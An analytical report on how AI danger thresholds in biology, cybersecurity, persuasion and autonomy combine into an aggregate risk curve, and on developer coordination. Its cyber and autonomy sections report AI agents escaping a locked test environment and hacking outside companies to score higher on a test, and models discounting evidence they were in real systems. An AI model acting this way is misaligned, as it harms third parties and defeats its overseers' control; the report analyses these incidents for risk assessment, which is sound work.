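# How separate AI danger thresholds add up to one risk curve, and which of them to coordinate on

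## What it means for separate danger thresholds to add up

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, may come to make severe harm possible in several unrelated ways. Specialists usually sort these into domains, or areas in which AI could cause severe harm. The most common are biology, cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy. Each domain has a danger threshold, the capability level at which severe harm becomes possible or much more likely. Nobody knows exactly where any of these thresholds lies, and a model could pass one long before it passes the next. Together, they can produce an overall risk that rises steadily as models improve, without jumping at any single level. AI companies and governments are now discussing limits on AI development, so they have to decide whether to base those limits on the separate thresholds, overall capability, or both.

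### The four domains and where the list came from

In biology, the usual worry is that a model gives step-by-step help to someone with a college education, a little money and no specialist training, who then makes and releases a pathogen that starts an epidemic. In cybersecurity, the reference case is NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack that did an estimated $10 billion of damage. A model that finds software flaws quickly could make attacks like it common. In persuasion, one example is a campaign in which a model chats with millions of voters and changes votes far more cheaply than television advertising does.

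Autonomy concerns AI systems that act without a human directing them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The damage was minimal, but Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, put the possible cost at hundreds of billions of dollars.

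The list grew out of company practice. From late 2023, the leading developers published voluntary policies that tied stronger protections to particular capabilities, but they explained little about how they had chosen those capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, tried to supply some of the missing reasoning in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). He used "tripwire" to mean a capability that should trigger strong and possibly costly protections. He chose the four domains because, as far as he knew, every major effort to set such thresholds or test for dangerous capabilities fell within or close to them.

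Karnofsky then talked to company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes and subject experts, made rough damage estimates with collaborators, and redrafted. A threat needed a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. Six tripwires met this standard. Two concerned chemical and biological weapons (one for helping a novice, the other for raising a middling state programme to the level of top experts), two concerned cyber operations, and one concerned cheap mass persuasion. The sixth, for autonomy, was the automation of AI research.

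The estimates behind the six domains are very uneven. For biology, Karnofsky cited COVID-19 and losses in the trillions. For the discovery of software flaws, he thought tens of billions of dollars a year plausible, but conceded that the case was probably weaker than for some other risks. He gave no figure for persuasion, and called the gravest dangers of automated AI research "speculative and highly debatable". He also disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president. He offered all this as a sketch for others to correct, and anyone adding up the domains today still faces the gaps he left.

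The number of thresholds in any sum depends partly on what people choose to count, and not everyone counts the same four. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes close. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the code's systemic risks as cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Persuasion is the threshold most easily left out. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes mandatory third-party testing for cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) covers cyber risk, biological risk and automated AI research, the categories that the main companies track.

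### Danger thresholds and policy thresholds

Unlike a danger threshold, which is a fact about the world, a policy threshold is the capability level that a company or a law has set as the trigger for safeguards. Safeguards are measures, such as misuse filters, restricted access and monitoring, that reduce the harm a model of a given capability can do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, has a policy threshold for AI that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. A policy threshold set below the danger threshold triggers safeguards early, which gets in the way of some harmless work, and one set above it triggers them late.

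A policy threshold is separate from the danger it addresses, so several policy thresholds can address the same danger. For the same cyber risk, OpenAI bases its main threshold on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind bases its main threshold on how much extra harm to expect. Anterola and colleagues observe that a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

The danger threshold can also move, because it depends on the world's defences. Karnofsky noted that tighter control over DNA synthesis, the manufacture of genetic material to order, could reduce the biological risk from the same model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. Any figure for a danger threshold therefore holds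 only for a stated level of protection. Better protection raises the threshold, and the theft of an unprotected copy of the model could suddenly lower it again.

### Cliff, staircase and smooth rise

Adding the domains requires two common measures. The first is a capability scale, a single number for ranking models. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Another is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, before any further training, so lower is better. Researchers also report it as perplexity. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

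The other measure is expected harm, which Anterola and colleagues calculate as the number of attempts in a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. As an invented example, if 100 people a year try to start an epidemic, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and a success causes $1 trillion in harm, expected harm is $10 billion a year. If an AI model makes each attempt ten times as likely to succeed, expected harm rises to $100 billion a year. The increase comes from uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it.

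The aggregate risk curve plots expected harm from all domains against capability. A domain's severity weight is its share of the total harm once models have passed every danger threshold. The table below shows three shapes the curve can take, along with one way events might turn out. Its values are invented. The total is 80 units of harm a year, and in the cases with four domains, each has a severity weight of one quarter, or 20 units.

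| Capability level | Cliff | Staircase | Smooth rise | One possible outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 80 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 6 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 80 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

On the cliff there is one danger threshold, at level 5, and all the harm arrives there. The staircase has four, at levels people know: cybersecurity at 2, biology at 4, autonomy at 6 and persuasion at 8. (The order of the first three follows Amodei's expectation in June 2026 that biological risks might soon follow the cyber risks already present, with autonomy not far behind. The place of persuasion is arbitrary.)

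Total expected harm rises smoothly if the thresholds in the same four domains are uncertain. Suppose the cyber threshold is equally likely to lie at level 1 or level 2. At level 1 there is a 50% chance of 20 units of harm, so expected harm is 10 units. By level 2 the threshold has certainly been crossed, and expected harm is 20. If the same is true of biology at levels 3 and 4, autonomy at 5 and 6, and persuasion at 7 and 8, the total grows by exactly 10 units at every level, forming a straight line.

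The slope describes expected harm, which can differ from the harm that actually occurs. The last column shows one possible outcome, in which the thresholds are at levels 1, 4, 5 and 8 and harm rises by 20 at each. The smooth column is the average of all sixteen such patterns of steps, none of which is smooth itself.

A single danger threshold worth all 80 units, equally likely to lie at any level from 1 to 8, would produce the same expected-harm figures as the smooth rise, growing by 10 units a level. But actual harm would stay at zero until the threshold was crossed, then jump to 80. With four modest steps, the first would do damage but also give warning of the rest, whereas a single hidden threshold would give no warning. Somebody who has only the expected-harm figures cannot tell which of these cases they describe, and would be wrong to take comfort from the gradual rise.

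Harm can also rise gradually within a single domain. If a model helps a few skilled attackers at one capability level and many less skilled ones at the next, the steps in the combined risk curve become less sharp.

### Why developers need to coordinate

A company that goes ahead with a more capable model keeps much of the gain, while the risk falls on everyone. If it holds back alone, it falls behind its rivals and the world still bears the risk from their models. Developers describe the problem similarly. Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy describes "a collective action problem", in which a responsible developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe, because those with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework*, calls the safety of frontier models "a global public good" and expects its own measures to protect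 society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. OpenAI's leaders have argued that a lack of shared standards puts more cautious companies at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

The argument is sincere, I think most readers of these documents would grant, but it is also convenient.

The first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* identifies the collective action problem as the company's main justification for the change. Companies can slow down alone to some extent. OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models in September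 2026 and said that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays of weeks are weak evidence that any company would hold back for a year while its rivals continued.

Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. This aim is usually called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. Amodei stresses that pacing does not mean halting training.

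The shape of the aggregate risk curve affects how easily developers can agree on where to slow down. If everyone could see the cliff in the table, every developer would have the same reason to stop at level 4, because the next level brings all 80 units of harm. On the smooth rise, level 4 is no more obvious a place to stop than level 3 or 5. A company that wants to go one level further can always argue that the extra risk is small, and its rivals can then make the same argument for the level after that.

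A cliff helps only if people can see it, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is hard. The company had hoped that evidence of a model reaching an important threshold would persuade other developers and governments to act too. Anthropic (2026), announcing version 3.0 of its policy, reported that the levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. The results of a long laboratory trial it supported were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards to its own models anyway, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to do the same.

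Developers can agree on a limit even where no natural threshold is visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such "common limits" in November 2026 (quoted at length in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Such a limit can create an overhang, which is unused progress that builds up under the limit and that developers can release quickly when someone lifts or breaks it. In the table, a jump from level 2 to level 6 adds 40 units of expected harm at once, even on the smooth rise.

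To build or judge an aggregate risk curve, analysts first need to locate the danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity, then those in persuasion and autonomy. Adding the domains together requires a common capability scale and a common harm scale. Analysts then need to determine whether the combined curve is smooth because risk actually rises gradually or only because the thresholds' locations are uncertain, and then how the curve's shape changes each developer's incentive to cooperate. They need all of this before they can soundly compare agreements on separate domain thresholds with an agreement on one overall limit, and choose between them or combine them.

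## Locating the danger thresholds in biology and cybersecurity

To place a domain on the aggregate risk curve, an analyst needs to know where serious harm begins, how uncertain that point is, whether harm increases suddenly or gradually there, and whether current models have passed it. In biology, most of the evidence comes from experiments with beginners. In cybersecurity, most of it comes from attacks on simulated networks and, since the summer of 2026, a few accidental break-ins to real networks.

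### Biology on paper

The best-known expert test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in difficult virus experiments. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026) reports that expert virologists with internet access scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and beat 94% of them. Claude Mythos 5.1, whose results Anthropic published in September 2026, scored 58%, one point below its predecessor. A one-point difference is too small to help locate a threshold. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought to matter most for real risks.

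A high score shows that a model has the knowledge, but not that a beginner can get at it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Participants worked through eight sets of written and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest, using either several AI models or only the internet. Those with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores for comparison. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

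Older models helped less. In an OpenAI trial with 100 participants, GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement over the internet, too small to be statistically significant, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a later trial in which Claude Sonnet 4 improved results by a factor of 1.70 and the stronger Claude Opus 4 by a factor of 2.53. These figures suggest that uplift grows with capability, though the tasks differed too much for them to form one series.

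A later trial tested complete plans instead of separate questions. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection describes asking beginners to plan the reconstruction of a virus, to find out whether its model, Beam, helped them more than a rival, Kimi K3. Graders looked for 14 elements that a plan would need to work in a laboratory. The trial was small and its results were not statistically significant. It was also designed to compare the two models, not to measure how much either helps beyond what the internet already offers.

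### Biology in the laboratory

The largest test of hands-on work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 to use the leading AI models with misuse filters switched off, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Nobody taught them the techniques. The three core tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus) modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

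In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) finished all three tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

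If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial with only nine finishers would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

### Why the written and laboratory results disagree

The two studies used models of about the same age, and their ranges do not overlap, since the range for the laboratory work ends at 2.62 and the range for the written tasks starts at 2.63. But the studies measured different things, and help with written tasks might not carry over to laboratory work for several reasons.

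Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors, and the others carried them forward. Beginners also get less out of a model than it can provide. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often beat the people using them. In Active Site's laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

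Another explanation is a lack of tacit knowledge, the feel for laboratory work that people usually acquire by doing it. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that people have to see some skills to learn them. For a while, this lack of tacit knowledge looked like the main explanation, which was comforting because better chatbots would not obviously fix it.

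Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) weakened that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by re-examining the participants' chats and notebooks. In the DNA task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but many of them had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 began the lab work with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice on a step that required no laboratory skill, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

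By a rough calculation, better advice could have raised the number of people in the AI group who completed the DNA task from 12 to about 25. This assumes that all 60 people who got as far as requesting materials would have had a workable plan, and that 41% of them would still have succeeded. The estimate is probably too high, because the people who found the right plan in 2025 may also have been more able. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

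On a risk curve, the written tests are best treated as marking the earliest point where the threshold could lie. A completed laboratory workflow would mark a later point, but it would still fall short of a weapon because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

### How biological risk grows with uplift

The last link, from skill to harm, rests on forecasts because nobody can run an experiment on epidemics. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach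 that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

The experts had also expected too much of models in the laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a second survey, which asked 77 forecasters to predict the Active Site result. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the actual share, and the virologists were the least accurate. Because the same community had predicted progress on the written test years too late, its errors run in both directions, which is a good reason to give the biological threshold a wide range.

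The second survey also contains the most direct evidence on the curve's shape. Forecasters estimated the yearly risk of an epidemic under several hypothetical results of a repeat trial. Their median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group finished the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. Each extra ten percentage points of success therefore adds about 0.2 points of yearly risk, which is almost a straight line. The steepness is much less certain. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza and plan an attack with it, the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That slope is roughly four times as steep, although making influenza and planning an attack is much harder than finishing the trial's tasks. The forecasters'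 line is also drawn through medians of widely varying estimates. Before they saw the trial's results, the middle half of their estimates for the baseline risk ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

A gradual rise in yearly risk would be hard to notice from events alone. The chance of no such epidemic in ten years is 97% at a yearly risk of 0.3%, and still 86% at 1.5%. A decade without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence about whether models have passed the threshold.

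### Whether current models have passed the biological threshold

Anthropic assesses the danger from known weapons and new weapons separately. For known weapons, it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5.1 can significantly help people with basic technical training, so it applies safeguards as if the model could. Developing new weapons depends on the expertise of a handful of world-leading specialists, and Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace them. Its biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. But the margin has been shrinking. When Anthropic assessed the earlier Mythos 5, it wrote that the judgment on new weapons was "much less clear" than before, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

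The company reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2 in November. In one exercise, teams that included specialists in viruses that infect bacteria wrote research plans with the model's help, and no plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the verdict but doubted that this kind of testing would catch the decisive model in advance. He also complained that Anthropic had not explained what score would have changed the verdict. That complaint seems fair, because a threshold without a number is hard to place on a curve.

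Others think that models passed the point long ago. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that the models of that time could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The laboratory trial is evidence against the strong version of this claim for beginners, but not for trained people, who may be the more pressing case. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*, 2026). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, reported that the users included state-backed research groups.

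Without safeguards, AI models may have passed the danger threshold in biology for known pathogens, but they have not passed it for new weapons. The risk rises gradually, from the models of mid-2025 to some that may be years away.

### Cybersecurity in a simulated network

Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on a simulated corporate network, the closest thing to a laboratory trial in cybersecurity. An agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence to take over the network. Anterola and colleagues collected the results for successive models. All but GPT-4o could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

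| Model | Release | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Runs that completed all 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

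Even on this one network, the threshold is a range rather than a single point. Anterola and colleagues treat the first complete runs, in April 2026, as a change of regime and would trigger stronger safeguards there. The last column does look like a sudden change, but with only ten runs per model, ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as about 30%, and two successes with anything from 3% to 56%. The number of steps completed had also been climbing for more than a year before any model finished. Success also depends on spending. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails on a small budget may succeed for an attacker with more money.

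Later models have advanced further in cybersecurity. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks such as turning software flaws into working attacks, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

### Why cyber harm ramps up

A long attack fails if any required step fails, so its chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success. Small gains in the reliability of each step can therefore greatly increase the chance that the whole attack succeeds. In the invented example below, every step has the same chance of success, and attackers face equal numbers of easy, medium and hard targets, which take 8, 16 and 32 steps.

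| Chance of success at each step | 8-step target | 16-step target | 32-step target | Average over all targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 3% | under 1% | 7% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 3% | 22% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 19% | 43% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 72% | 83% |

Success against the hard target barely rises until the model gets each step right 90% of the time, and then it climbs from 3% to 72%. Someone who tested only on that target would report an almost sudden jump. Average success across the targets starts to rise much earlier because the model succeeds against the easy ones first.

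Attackers vary as much as targets do. Anterola and colleagues sort them into five tiers, from low-skilled criminals who make many attempts to nation-state hackers. A skilled attacker can do the steps a model fails at and so benefits from a weaker model, while an unskilled one needs a model that can do nearly everything. The large number of attacks also smooths the total. The FBI alone received 859,532 internet crime complaints in 2024, so a rise in success rates should show up in the yearly damage, whereas a similar rise in the risk of an epidemic could go unnoticed for decades.

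Harm that was already rising gradually could still jump at some points. A new model reaches all its users on the same day, and a flaw in widely used software exposes many targets at once, as in the 2017 NotPetya attack.

### Evidence from real systems

A simulation cannot establish that a model could breach real networks, but in 2026 several developers learned by accident that their models could. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests; CBS News described the last as "the fourth of its kind". The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic's review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real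 and pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. OpenAI's agents had done so in July, after escaping a locked test environment.

These cases show that AI agents can get into some real organisations' systems without a person directing each step. To estimate how often they succeed, an analyst would also need to know how many systems the models tried and how well the owners had protected them.

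Anterola and colleagues report that TitanCA, a system of cooperating agents, found 203 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. They classify this as autonomous discovery, one level below breaking into a hardened target unaided, which they do not think any model has been shown to do.

How much AI adds to actual crime is less clear. Anterola and colleagues had to assume most of the numbers that link a model's test results to successful attacks, and they want to replace those assumptions with data from individual incidents. The capability side of the cyber threshold therefore has stronger evidence behind it than the harm side.

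Without safeguards, AI models have passed the cybersecurity danger threshold for some ordinary networks, but they have not been shown to pass it for hardened ones. The threshold is a ramp, with risk rising gradually across it. Its width is months of model progress at the low end and unknown at the high end.

### How defences move the thresholds

Both estimates assume unprotected models facing the defences of 2026, and better defences would raise the thresholds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of an epidemic was then 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get around the safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, the two measures removed about nine-tenths of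 the risk added by AI. If the danger threshold were a yearly risk of 1%, these defences would take the same model from above the threshold to well below it.

Anthropic already sells one underlying model at two levels of protection, as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Such safeguards can also obstruct legitimate research, as when Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

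In cybersecurity, the required protection may be very strong. Using illustrative numbers, Anterola and colleagues calculate that keeping the added damage below $1 billion a year would require reducing attackers' effective access to a model like Mythos Preview to about 1.5% of what a public release gives them. They do not claim that any existing access restrictions achieve this.

Attackers and defenders can also use the same capability. A model that finds a flaw helps whoever acts first, and once the owner has fixed the flaw, an attacker needs another one or a better model. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that standard methods for measuring cyber risk were designed for human attackers with fairly stable abilities, so the methods cannot keep up with rapid changes in which weaknesses attackers can exploit.

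Defences can also weaken as models improve. Some developers withhold details of specialised biological AI tools to limit misuse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test of whether general coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information, and warns that success would undermine this protection. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are even harder to protect because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot restore them. For those models, the relevant threshold is the unprotected one, which only external defences such as DNA screening and repaired software can raise.

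## Locating the danger thresholds in persuasion and autonomy

Researchers have run experiments with tens of thousands of people to measure how persuasive AI models are, but nobody has linked the results to a level of severe harm. The harm from autonomy is easier to describe. The clearest warning of it so far is the speed of AI progress, which no test of a single model can measure.

### How persuasive AI models are

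In most persuasion experiments, participants chat with a model that argues for or against a political position, then rate how much they agree with that position. Researchers compare their ratings with a control group's and report the difference in percentage points. An effect of 10 points means that average agreement moved by 10 points on a 100-point scale, not that one person in ten changed their vote.

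*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments on what makes a model persuasive, with 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in model scale added about 1.6 points to the persuasive effect. Further training aimed at persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%, and prompting raised it by up to 27%. If a model starts with an effect of 10 points, a 51% gain adds about 5 points, roughly as much as a thousandfold increase in scale. The training and prompting also made the models' claims less accurate.

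Persuasion is awkward to place on a risk curve because two models with the same pretraining loss can differ a good deal in persuasiveness, and a campaign could train an older model to argue better than a newer one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since compared models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five classes of human persuader, among them professional political canvassers. Across 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, the models changed political attitudes more than the experts did. Models probably crossed this threshold earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested four newer models on 6,157 people in November 2025, notes that the previous generation had already surpassed human performance.

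A model's advantage over human persuaders in cost and reach may matter more than its advantage in skill. If the danger threshold were the skill of a human expert, models would have passed it by 2025. But campaigns have long employed skilled persuaders without catastrophe, and each of those persuaders can hold only a few conversations at once.

People may also change their opinions without changing their behaviour. To test this, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both in 14,779 British adults. Models urged them to act on one of eight causes, for example by signing a real petition with their name and email address or donating money. The conversations had sizeable effects on what people did, which makes it harder to dismiss the earlier findings that attitudes moved by 10 points or more. But signing a petition takes very little effort, and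 the researchers recruited their participants, whereas a real campaign would have to find people willing to start the conversation.

### Whether persuasion has a danger threshold at all

The experiments suggest that the danger from persuasion rises gradually. Scale, training and prompting each add a few points, and none of the results show a level at which people suddenly become easy to persuade. Opposing campaigns can also use the same models, so some of their effects should cancel out.

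The case for a tipping point depends on what happens when many people use such models at once. Suppose a campaign's model talks to 10% of voters and moves 3% of those from the leading candidate to the trailing one. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 0.6 percentage points, which isn't enough to change the result if the leader was ahead by 1 point. If the same model talks to 20% of voters, the margin moves by 1.2 points and the other candidate wins. Voters also influence each other. If some will reject an election result only when enough others do, persuading a few more people to reject it could lead many others to do the same.

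Neither argument establishes a capability level. In the example the model never improves, and the step comes entirely from its reach, which depends on cost and on how well online platforms detect automated accounts. Because elections have different margins, the expected number of changed results across many elections rises gradually as campaigns reach more voters, even though each result flips all at once. The tipping point is most worrying when a single election has very large stakes.

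Without a level to write down, persuasion is hard to turn into a policy threshold, and some companies have dropped it from their frameworks.

AI models are now more persuasive than expert human persuaders, but there is not yet evidence to locate a danger threshold in persuasion. The best estimate is that the risk had begun to rise slowly by 2025. It could jump if campaigns use such models on a very large scale, but no one has measured the chance of such a jump.

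### What severe harm from autonomy would look like

Autonomy involves two dangers. AI systems may act against the wishes of the people running them and do damage that those people cannot easily stop. AI may also do so much of AI research that progress becomes too fast for humans to oversee.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees of loss of control by how much harm an event does and how hard it is to stop. A "deviation" is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps great sacrifice. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 look like deviations. The network of hijacked computers that Amodei fears would be bounded loss of control.

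Severity therefore rises gradually, then jumps at the point where people can no longer recover. Stix and colleagues do not say how capable a model must be to reach any of the three degrees. They focus on how people use a system and on its access to resources and permissions, because researchers still know little about which capabilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. The same model could be harmless in a sealed test environment and dangerous with a company's passwords, so any autonomy threshold holds only for stated permissions.

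### How long a task models can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of autonomy, the time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then give the same tasks to models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a longer horizon can do more before a person needs to step in.

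Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models' horizons, the length of tasks they can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, so models in late 2027 would complete tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

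The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times, including those for tasks that no person had finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon of 27 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At METR's pace, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to a little over four months of progress, which is a tolerable error for dating a threshold.

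The same multiple on METR's chart can also represent different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A sudden jump within the shorter range may reflect only a small improvement in the model.

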